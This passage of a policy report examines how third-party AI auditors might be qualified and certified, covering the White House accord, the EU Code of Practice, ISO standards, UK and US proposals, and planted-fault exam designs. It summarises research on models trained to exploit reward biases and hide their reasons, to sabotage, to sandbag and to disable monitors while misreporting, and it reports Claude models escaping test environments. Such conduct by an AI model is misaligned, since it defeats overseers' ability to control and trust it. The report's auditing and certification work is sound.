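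Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, and three about their background. One expert said that writers leave such details out because they are short of time, or because they think the technical description is enough to show the quality of the work.

The table compares how these sources describe their own methods, with the OpenAI advert included for contrast.

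| Source | Where the items came from | Who rated their importance | Are KSAs linked to tasks? | Checked against performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javadi and colleagues | Known weaknesses in AI systems and research on red teaming | Abstract mentions no raters | Abstract mentions no links | Abstract mentions no check |
| CEN-CENELEC | Existing job frameworks, current practice and expert consensus | Workshop members agree on the text; no ratings described | Annexes match skills to whole roles | None described |
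| DoD | A framework based on earlier cybersecurity standards | Items marked as core or additional; no ratings shown | Both listed for each role; no links shown | None shown |
| Staufer and colleagues | 25 papers and 10 expert interviews | The researchers scored how strongly each paper recommended an item | No task list | No |
| OpenAI | The employer | No ratings shown | No | No |

On this evidence, none of the lists could support an examination the way a practice analysis does. The European draft's annexes match skills to whole roles, which helps someone choose a course but does not show which task would suffer if a person lacked a skill. The DoD list would be the best starting point for a proper survey because its items are already tasks. Some of them are too vague to rate, however. For example, "Provide quality assurance of AI products throughout their lifecycle" could cover most of what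 a testing department does.

The disclosure questions could eventually help with the missing column, by adding auditors' expertise to a register of audits and the faults found afterwards.

### Where the sources agree and differ

The sources agree most on the need for both AI and security knowledge. OpenAI asks for both, as do Javadi and colleagues, and DoD expects its testers to attack AI tools. Brundage and colleagues want third-party auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Reporting is another common requirement. OpenAI wants findings explained to people with different backgrounds, DoD's testers take their concerns to leadership, and several of the red teamers in China described trouble with reporting.

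This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are not independent. DoD's framework was developed from the NICE framework for cybersecurity jobs, the European draft extends older technology frameworks, and *Audit Cards* summarises published papers. If a skill was missing from the earlier documents, it could easily be missing from the later ones too.

The sources differ over whether a tester should also propose repairs. OpenAI and DoD both expect it, and some of the interviewed red teamers did it every day. The task could be essential for an employee but improper for an outside auditor, who would be judging their own work if they later certified the repaired system.

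Brundage and colleagues ask auditors for governance knowledge, which OpenAI does not list among its requirements for red teamers. OpenAI requires all of its red teamers to be able to program, while *Audit Cards* has no separate question about programming. Language skills get little attention, although *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most testing takes place only in English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and a team that speaks only English could miss this.

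Coping with disturbing material and resisting pressure from managers are prominent in the research on red teamers, but neither appears in OpenAI's advert. A survey of practitioners based only on adverts and official lists would omit both.

### One job or several

The DoD list suggests that these differences arise because the sources describe different jobs. A presentation from AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications and electronics, shows the department's AI test and evaluation specialist as a separate role from its AI risk and ethics specialist. The department has a third role for people who audit information technology programmes.

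Research on AI audits is much less clear about who does what. Over half of the 58 documents covered in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the August 2026 review, specify no auditor role. Most of those that use the word "auditor" don't indicate the person's position, qualifications or skills.

The review identified at least ten kinds of participant, including developers, domain specialists, end-users, managers and outside suppliers. About two-thirds of the documents describe several of them sharing the work, with an average of three roles per audit. In one audit of software that reads medical scans, a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reviewing every case the software got wrong. Neither could have done the audit alone, and a list of skills for "the auditor" would not accurately describe either of them.

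Who takes part in an audit depends largely on what it examines. Developers often check whether data passes correctly from one component to the next, because they have access to the components. Specialists and users more often examine what happens when people rely on the system at work. Nearly three-quarters of the audits took an internal approach, so access may explain these roles as much as skill does. The documents date from before December 2024, so auditors may now divide the work differently.

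Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditing organisation without enough expertise of its own could hire subcontractors or join a consortium. This is more realistic than looking for one person with all the necessary expertise. Suppose that one in five experienced testers has deep expertise in evaluation, and that the same is true for safety, security and governance. If expertise in each area is independent of the others, only about one tester in 625 has all four. Real skills probably overlap more than that, but a certificate that required depth in all four areas would still exclude most good specialists.

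The evidence therefore points to several jobs that share some requirements, such as planning a sound test, interpreting its result and reporting it honestly. A survey of practitioners could show how much these jobs overlap. Practitioners should also be asked whether each skill is needed by everyone on a team or by only one member. For example, a team that tests a medical chatbot needs someone who understands medicine, but its statistician does not need that knowledge.

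## Current rules and certificates for third-party AI auditors

The main American and European rules on outside testing of frontier AI models (the most advanced models) do not require individual testers to hold a certificate. They set requirements for the team or firm instead, or let the developer choose the auditor.

| Rule or scheme | Who has to qualify | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not specified | The developer |
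| EU Code of Practice | The evaluation team and the outside evaluator | The developer, subject to checks by the EU's AI Office |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The firm that certifies management systems | An accreditation body |
| UK plan | Individuals, under a future scheme | Not yet decided |
| Personal certificates | The individual | The body that runs the exam |
| Embedded evaluators | Organisations named in an agreement | The developer |

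### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls are working. Finally, an independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

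The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord's text mentions possible future laws or regulations.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan lists them:

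| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for building technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls and try to convene the independent board committee |

There is no deadline for auditors to finish their work, so a developer can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor may also start before the developer has the minimum standards that an audit would normally check.

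The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. Suppose a developer has a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. One firm might check that the developer has a written policy for the filter and that staff read its alerts, and discover that nobody reads them at weekends. Another might spend three weeks trying to get past the filter and discover an attack that never triggers an alert. Both firms could say they had assessed whether the filter works.

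Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. She adds that people who understand model behaviour and people who understand internal controls can both contribute, but neither group is automatically able to assess every part of an AI system.

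Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another professional auditor, likewise argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. The accord does lack such rules, but the critics' commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about their remedies, since accreditation for one kind of audit does not establish competence in another.

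### The EU's conditions for outside evaluators

The European Union describes in more detail who counts as qualified. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with chemical weapons or the loss of human control over a model. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have a strong incentive to sign it because regulators will assume that those who follow it are complying with the Act. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August.

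The Code's safety chapter, available in *AI Act Documents*, an unofficial online collection, starts with the team. People who evaluate a model must between them have technical expertise and knowledge of the risk in question. The Code gives three indications of either:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk which is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
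- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, comparable experience from study or from related work.

The first and third resemble the point method of scoring job applicants, which predicts performance poorly. The second is closer to the behavioural consistency method because it concerns something a person has achieved. But someone who invents a good test of hacking ability may still be careless when running other people's tests. All three are easy to check from a CV, which probably explains their appeal.

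Developers must also bring in independent external evaluators, who face stricter conditions. They need significant expertise in the risk as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. A firm of virologists that had never tested a model would not qualify as an external evaluator, although a virologist with a doctorate could strengthen a developer's own team.

The evaluator also needs suitable information security and must agree to protect any trade secrets it will see. Security requires skill as well as trustworthiness, because a tester who sets up an evaluation environment has to know how to contain the model. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from such environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. None of the five tasks in the invented examination described earlier covers containment.

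Much of the Code concerns what developers should provide to evaluators. Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safety measures. Testing that version helps them tell whether a model cannot do something or is refusing to. They also need enough computing power to repeat tests and enough engineering support to find bugs that make a model look weak. For most risks and methods, the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for testing. The developer may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a later model on the test questions.

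### When developers can go without one

The rule on external evaluators has two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that already counts as safe. The developer must know of no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A developer's new flagship model would rarely meet that condition.

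The other exception applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint an adequately qualified evaluator. The developer must then account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. A 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing takes eight working weeks, not counting contract negotiations, so a company that releases models every few months has to start looking well before each model is ready.

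This exception also gives developers an incentive to define "adequately qualified" strictly. Kalkar and colleagues found that qualified evaluators are scarce, and the stricter a developer's definition, the more likely its search is to fail, which could leave a model with no outside evaluation. A shared public standard would make it easier to tell a genuine shortage from an unreasonable search.

The European Commission's AI Office has begun to write requirements for external organisations that evaluate a developer's AI. It called for experts in June 2026, and the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) describes the planned requirements. These do not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint to conduct its own evaluations.

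The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* proposes a system that scores evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk and the skills to test for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations attended an online workshop on 15 July, where participants suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its report on 21 October and presents the proposal as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

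Averaging the scores in such a system can hide an evaluator's lack of independence. Suppose one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for qualification but 3 for independence, because most of its income comes from the developer it is testing. Another gets 6 for each. Both average 6, but the second is the better choice because it is competent and can afford to lose the developer as a client. Requiring a minimum score for each quality would avoid this problem.

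The Commission chose participants partly for their experience evaluating general-purpose models. These people know the work best, but many could later be scored under the system they helped shape.

### Auditing a management system

Some AI audits examine how a company is run and involve little or no testing of its models. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. A company can hire a certification body to check whether its management system meets the standard.

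ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. It adds AI-specific conditions to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. Under the general standard, a certification body must define the competence each role requires, assess its staff against that definition and keep records. The audit team needs the right knowledge as a group, so a technical expert who is not an auditor can join it and work under an auditor's direction. To protect its impartiality, a certification body must not sell advice on management systems.

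The firm is therefore responsible for its auditors' competence, and an accreditation body checks the firm. The UK's accreditation body, UKAS, was still piloting accreditation for this kind of AI certification in September 2025, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Each certification body has to work out what its own auditors need to know, so a published job analysis would be immediately useful here.

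Anthropic's experience illustrates the difference between the two kinds of audit. In January 2025 it announced that Schellman, Desai's firm, had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. By September 2026 it had reported the four cases of Claude models accessing outside systems. The incidents do not show that the certificate was undeserved, because an auditor could correctly find that a company assesses its risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its incidents. The company's next model could still escape from a test environment, and an evaluator would have to test that model to find out whether it would.

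Some newer products combine the two. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the firm AIUC. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, which covers a company's controls, with a certificate based on quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Accountants have long experience with SOC 2 examinations, but the technical tests require people who can attack an agent and interpret what it does.

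### The UK's planned profession

The UK roadmap instead starts with individuals. The government considered certifying people, certifying the processes they use and accrediting their firms. It decided that certifying or registering people had the most potential in the near term, mainly because the market and its technical standards were not mature enough for the other two.

The roadmap was a plan for building a profession, not a working scheme. The government said it would convene a consortium of professional and standards bodies, which would write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year and support work on a skills and competencies framework. A certificate or register would come later, possibly with AI auditing as the first speciality, but the roadmap gives no date for the certificate. Certificates in AI assurance already existed, but the government found their quality hard to judge,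 and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, did preliminary research for the government on the skills auditors need. It found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and the sector that uses the system. Governance roles need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical roles need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. Auditors also have to evaluate a system's wider effects on society. Firms mostly train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive or have little practical use.

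These findings support the idea that AI auditing is more than one job. They come partly from a roundtable with firms that sell AI assurance, so they are a reasonable starting point for a survey but can't replace one. The roadmap does not describe any task ratings or any check on whether the listed skills lead to better audits.

The UK is well placed to collect that evidence, because a validity study might need only a few hundred people and the country's AI assurance sector employs an estimated 12,500. Most of these workers probably do not test frontier models, though, so evidence about the whole sector could be of little use for understanding that speciality. The government cites the UK Cyber Security Council as a model. The Council has one general standard of professional competence with separate specialities within it, and the same structure would let an AI certificate distinguish a governance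 auditor from a red teamer.

### American proposals

Several American proposals would have the government approve the organisations that check AI developers, which Kalkar and colleagues call independent verification organisations. For example, under SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms, based on each body's plan for keeping the risks of the models it certified to an acceptable level. Certification would be voluntary and would help developers defend themselves against lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

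SB 813 would have judged competence mostly at the level of the organisation. This would have let a verification body recruit unusual specialists and change its methods quickly. But a body could have an excellent plan and staff who lack the skills to carry it out, so the attorney general's office would have needed its own experts to detect the problem.

The Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, came closer to addressing skills. It would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to develop voluntary guidelines for AI assurance. An advisory committee would have recommended criteria for certifying the individuals and organisations that do this work. The committee could have commissioned a job analysis before anyone wrote a certification exam. Congress did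 not pass the bill before the session ended.

### Certificates for individuals

Some professional associations have started certifying AI auditors without waiting for governments. ISACA, an association for information technology auditors, launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor, which normally requires five years of relevant work, although study can replace up to three of them. The certificate is therefore designed to teach auditors about AI. Someone who has tested language models for years but never trained as an auditor would have to get the audit qualification first.

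At its launch, the exam consisted of 90 multiple-choice questions, which candidates had two and a half hours to answer. ISACA divided them among three subjects:

| Subject | Share of the exam | Approximate questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance and risk | 33% | 30 |
| AI operations | 46% | 41 |
| AI auditing tools and techniques | 21% | 19 |

The operations part covers managing data, changes, security threats and incidents, along with techniques for testing AI. These topics suit someone who audits a bank's use of AI, but they give much less evidence of whether a person can test a frontier model. A multiple-choice question can show that a candidate knows not to tune prompts on the questions that produce the final score, but it can't show whether the candidate would notice, 300 transcripts into a test, that the model has found the answer file.

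ISACA bases its longer-established exams on a practice analysis. For its AI exam, launched in 2025, no ratings linking the questions to tasks appear to be public, and no published study appears to have examined whether certificate holders carry out better audits. The lack of a study is unsurprising, since the comparable medical studies took years of follow-up, but it leaves buyers with only the exam's content to judge the certificate by.

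The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance with no entry requirement. The UK government's research lists it, along with training in cybersecurity, data science, internal audit and software engineering, as a possible source of some of the skills AI auditors need. The research found no clear and accessible route into the occupation. A person could collect several of these certificates without ever testing an AI model under supervision.

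### Evaluators inside the developers

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators much closer access than before, and did not use any of these certificates to choose them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

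Anthropic likened the six to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits the access they were given better than the way they were appointed. In the United States, public agencies employ, train and test bank examiners and decide where to send them, whereas Anthropic itself chose METR and agreed the terms with it.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

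METR's first months at Anthropic give some idea of how such terms work in practice. In November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Despite its close access, it also criticised the company in a separate review, which said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would with a full report, so the competence of the six people inside the company matters more.

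Choosing organisations by reputation is a reasonable way to start when few have the necessary experience. METR's record of published evaluations is more direct evidence of ability than a multiple-choice exam. But new firms have had no chance to build a reputation. Reputation also belongs to the organisation, while the quality of the work depends on the people it sends.

The European Commission is also seeking experts' views on embedded evaluations, in its *Call for participants* for another workshop. One difficulty will be reconciling these evaluations with the AI Office's condition that evaluators be free from a developer's operational influence, because people who work inside a company for months depend on it for data, computing power and permission to stay.

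## Ways to certify AI auditors and the evidence for each

A certifying body could test what auditors know, watch them search models for hidden faults, score their past work, or approve the firms that employ them. Nobody appears to have compared these methods on AI auditors. The evidence comes from other occupations and from a few experiments in which researchers hid faults in models for people to find.

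| Design | How it works | What a pass would support |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge exam | Candidates answer written questions | They know the facts and methods |
| Planted-fault exam | Candidates examine models, some with a hidden fault | They can find faults like those in the exam |
| Scored record | Raters judge evaluations the candidates have already done | They have done good work before |
| Accreditation | An outside body inspects a firm or team | The organisation can staff and check its audits |

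### A knowledge exam

A knowledge exam would follow the usual steps in licensing, from a practice analysis to a pass mark. Hundreds of candidates can take it on the same day, and two hours is enough to cover many topics. This design also has the best evidence from other fields. Doctors who scored higher on written exams had fewer upheld complaints, and job knowledge tests have an average validity of about .40.

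However, knowledge of AI goes out of date faster than most medical knowledge. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who had experience auditing or evaluating AI, writing standards or training auditors. One said that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. The safest questions are therefore about things that change slowly, such as sampling error and conflicts of interest. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), a speaker from BCS, the British professional body for computing, gives a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability as an example of what auditors need.

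Candidates could cheat on an exam by memorising leaked questions or secretly consulting a language model. Supervised test centres and a large question bank would help, but a large bank is expensive for an exam with few candidates. The more serious limitation of an exam is that someone can know what cheating by a model looks like and still overlook it in a long transcript.

### A practical exam with planted faults

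In a planted-fault exam, the examiners train some models to misbehave and leave others sound, and candidates have to work out which are which. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early trial of the idea. Researchers taught a model that the automated system scoring its answers had 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. They trained the model to exploit these biases and to hide its reasons. Four teams investigated without knowing any of this, and three discovered that the model was exploiting the biases. In the best team, one researcher found the crucial training data after 90 minutes.

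That trial had one faulty model and no sound ones, so it could not measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a test that was closer to an exam. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two without that training. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who audits Anthropic's models before release then had two hours to judge the models and got all five right, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do one time in 32.

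The automated agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but left it out when summarising thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This is good evidence that the exam can test a skill auditors need, although newer agents may need less human help. But only one person took the exam, so the result provides little evidence about whether it can separate good auditors from poor ones.

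#### Which faults to plant

An exam for AI auditors could include these kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | What the candidate has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model disables a safety monitor and reports that it has repaired it | Read transcripts closely |
| Hidden ability | A model does badly only when it is being tested | Draw out its full ability |
| Conditional behaviour | A model gives one company's staff nothing but praise | Vary who seems to be asking |
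| Broken test | The answers are stored where the model can read them | Check how the model got its score |
| Unsupported claim | A safety report concludes more than its tests can show | Compare the claim with the evidence |

The last two need no specially trained model, so they are cheap to produce, and they are closer to an evaluator's daily work.

The sound models in an auditor's exam should also have oddities. In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team trained some models to underperform on tests and others as decoys. Some of the models had harmless but distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. These habits caused false alarms in detection methods that had worked at first. A candidate who reports every oddity as a fault would rightly do badly on such an exam.

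Examiners also have to control difficulty. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an automated investigator found the same planted behaviours much more easily when models had learned them from invented documents than from example conversations. The investigator's tools also affected its success. In one group of models, it never detected a hidden opposition to AI regulation by chatting, but it succeeded 88% of the time with a tool that reads a model's internal activity. All candidates should therefore have the same tools, and examiners should try out every faulty model before using it.

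#### How many faults an exam needs

Suppose a competent auditor finds 80% of faults like those in the exam, a weak one finds 50%, and the pass mark is 70%. If each fault is an independent trial, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a wrong result.

| Planted faults | Needed to pass | Competent candidates who fail | Weak candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 17% |
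| 20 | 14 | 9% | 6% |
| 40 | 28 | 4% | 1% |

With five faults, the exam fails a quarter of competent candidates. If half of all candidates are weak, about one in five of those who pass will be weak. Resits make this worse, because a weak candidate who can sit the exam three times has a 46% chance of passing at least once. With 20 faults, that chance is 16%.

Even 20 faults may be fewer than they seem, because someone who knows how to find one kind of sabotage will probably find the next. If the exam has n faults, with m of each kind, and success on two faults of the same kind correlates at ρ, the exam is worth roughly

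n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent faults. With ρ = .30, four kinds of five faults each are worth about 9, while ten kinds of two each are worth about 15. Examiners should therefore add new kinds of fault before they add more of the same.

#### Scoring false alarms

A candidate could catch every faulty model by flagging all the models, so the exam also needs a limit on false alarms. For example, an exam with 20 faulty models and 10 sound ones could pass candidates who find at least 14 faults and flag no more than two sound models. Candidates would get one description per model, and a fault would count as found only if they described it correctly.

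A competent candidate who wrongly flags 10% of sound models has a 93% chance of staying within the limit on wrong flags. Their chance of passing both parts is about 85%, compared with 91% for finding the faults alone. Someone who flags 60% of sound models has about a 1% chance of staying within the limit. Two sound models, as in the test by Treutlein and colleagues, would be far too few, because a candidate who flags half of all sound models would have a one-in-four chance of flagging neither.

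Examiners can learn more by having candidates state how likely each model is to be faulty. In Anthropic's test, the researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. A standard penalty for such answers is

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a faulty model and 0 for a sound one. A candidate who answers 97% loses almost nothing (.0009) if the model is faulty and .94 if it is sound. An answer of 50% costs .25 either way. On average, candidates lose least by stating what they really believe, which is also what a developer needs from an auditor before a release.

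Anthropic's researcher had 24 minutes per model. At that pace, 30 models would take 12 hours, or two long days, after an automated agent had prepared the transcripts. Subtle faults would take longer. A certifying body could spread the exam over several sittings, or make many of the faults broken tests and unsupported claims.

#### How candidates could cheat, and what the exam misses

Some faulty models are already public. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model with the hidden objective so that others could test their methods on it. Candidates can practise on this copy, but it can't be a secret exam question because it is public. Candidates might also pick out a faulty exam model without finding its fault, by comparing it with the public model it came from and seeing that it had been retrained.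 To prevent this, examiners can retrain the sound models too, on harmless material.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. The AI Security Institute warns that its artificial method of making models underperform may not resemble what a deceptive model would do. Anthropic notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. The exam leaves out much of an audit, including agreeing its scope, interviewing staff and standing by an unwelcome finding. Work sample tests predict job performance moderately well on average, but nobody has checked whether people who find planted faults do better audits.

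### A scored record of past evaluations

Scoring past work avoids the artificiality of an exam. Candidates would submit evaluations they had worked on, and trained raters would score these submissions as in the behavioural consistency method, which has a published validity of .45, or about .31 on a more cautious estimate.

Candidates will submit their best work. Suppose an auditor has done 20 evaluations, four of them badly. If she picks three to submit, the raters will see none of the bad ones. If the certifying body draws three at random from a complete list, it has a 51% chance of including at least one bad evaluation, and drawing six raises the chance to 79%. Candidates might also claim a colleague's work or have a language model improve the write-up. An interview about why they rejected a particular explanation would expose some of these cases.

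A polished report can still be wrong, so the certifying body should have someone repeat a few of the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues suggest inspecting audits by having a separate auditor redo the work with the same access. They also propose measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Repeating an audit can cost as much as the original, and developers would have to show confidential material to another person, so it is realistic to repeat only a small sample of audits.

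This design suits experienced people, because newcomers have no record to submit. Someone who has only tested easy systems may also look better than someone who tested hard ones, so raters would need to judge the decisions an auditor made as well as the number of faults found.

### Accreditation of firms and teams

An accreditor would read a firm's procedures, check its staff's qualifications, watch an audit and repeat some finished ones. It could withdraw approval from firms that did poor work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* advocates a version in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to check AI systems against them. Competition could improve methods, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose who checks them. A bill in the New York State Senate would have a state office accredit outside verifiers and review its rules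 every year to reflect changes in the market and the science.

The best argument for accreditation is that the organisation affects results, as it did for hospital patients in Pennsylvania. But that does not show that an inspector can tell a good organisation from a bad one, and there is no direct evidence for AI audit firms. The UK government expects general requirements for these firms to be hard to write because their services differ so much.

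A firm could show the accreditor its best people and then send junior staff to the next client, or meet the requirements only on paper. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that companies could satisfy some criteria in the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 with very little work or an enormous amount. Unannounced checks on finished audits would be harder to prepare for than a scheduled visit.

Heavy requirements can also drive out small firms. Another interviewee said this had largely happened with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, where the logistical demands favoured the largest firms.

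### The case for professional certification, and the doubts

Buyers have trouble judging an audit because a careless one and a thorough one may both find nothing. A certificate would give buyers some evidence of competence and give auditors a reason to invest in training. It could also be revoked if an auditor behaved badly. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed stressed revocation and wanted regulators to enforce it.

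*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes accrediting both individuals and organisations. Individuals would first show a basic command of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, alignment, information security or biosecurity. Organisations could qualify through their accredited staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited work, such as technical analysis. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would inspect the work and revoke accreditation where necessary.

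The proposed scheme is sensible, but it is not backed by evidence that the people it endorses do better audits. Critics also doubt that the field is ready, because its methods are immature and a certificate could make them look more settled than they are. The UK government raises this concern about certifying audit processes, and it also applies to certifying people if the exam rewards one approved method. A planted-fault exam largely avoids this problem because candidates can use any method that finds the fault.

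Certification can also keep people out, as the 150-hour rule did in accounting. Groves and colleagues point out that requiring experience limits who can enter, while meeting very broad requirements is weak evidence of competence. They propose separate tracks, with an entry level for newcomers. Brundage and colleagues would also train academic researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and could use the extra income. A certifying body can help by letting anyone sit the exam, whatever their degree or employer.

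Engineers who write the certification requirements might leave out knowledge they don't have. One interviewee said, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." Someone who has studied housing discrimination may be the best person to design a fairness test for a tool that allocates homes, even if they would fail a programming exam. Certifiers could recognise that knowledge with endorsements for particular sectors, and could let uncertified specialists join a team to cover subjects that have no endorsement.

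If leading practitioners don't bother to get certified, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience, as Groves and colleagues warn. The organisers can reduce this risk by recruiting respected practitioners to sit the first exam and publishing the results without names. If these practitioners do no better than beginners, the exam needs revising.

The hardest objection to answer is that certifying auditors can give false assurance. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits' central measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. A tool that picked 20% of every group at random would get a perfect ratio of 1 and be useless for hiring. Better-qualified auditors would calculate the ratio more carefully, but it still would not show whether the tool picks good candidates. According to CDT, the law's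 scope also appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

The public may also read too much into a certificate. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. An auditor with a general certificate might also overestimate what it covers and declare a medical system safe without understanding medicine. Every certificate should therefore name the kinds of system and task it covers, and audit reports should state which important questions nobody examined.

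It is also unclear who should run the scheme. Many people interviewed for *Going pro?* thought their own organisation was best placed to run it. Brundage and colleagues want the oversight body's board to include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. That would help, since both industries have a stake in how strict the rules are.

### Certifying people, teams or both

*Going pro?* identifies technical, legal and risk-management knowledge as the core of the work. The interviewees doubted that one person could have deep expertise in all three and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists. At ICAEW's conference, an AI governance specialist called the work a "team sport".

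Testing a whole team sounds like the obvious solution, but one strong member can carry the rest. Suppose one person finds 80% of faults, three others find 30% each, and their successes are independent. Together they find

1 − .20 × .70³ = 93%.

If the strong member leaves, the other three find 66%, and a certificate in the team's name would no longer describe the current team.

Separate exams for individual certificates would not test whether specialists can explain their work to one another, which Groves and colleagues stress they have to do. A lawyer may know what a rule requires and a data scientist may know how to measure it, but the audit can still fail if they misunderstand each other.

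It makes more sense to certify individuals in specialities and check the mix of specialities on each audit team. Before the work starts, the lead auditor would list the claims under examination and name the people qualified to examine each one. A claim that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon needs a biologist and an evaluator who can draw out the model's full ability. A claim that staff respond to alerts within an hour needs someone who can interview them and inspect the records.

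Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. They cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. But a lead auditor on a fixed fee can save money by leaving out a specialist, so someone else should check who is on the team. The oversight body could do this before the riskiest audits and for a random sample of the rest. It could also occasionally run a planted-fault exercise for a whole team to see whether its members combine their evidence well.

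### Competence, independence and access

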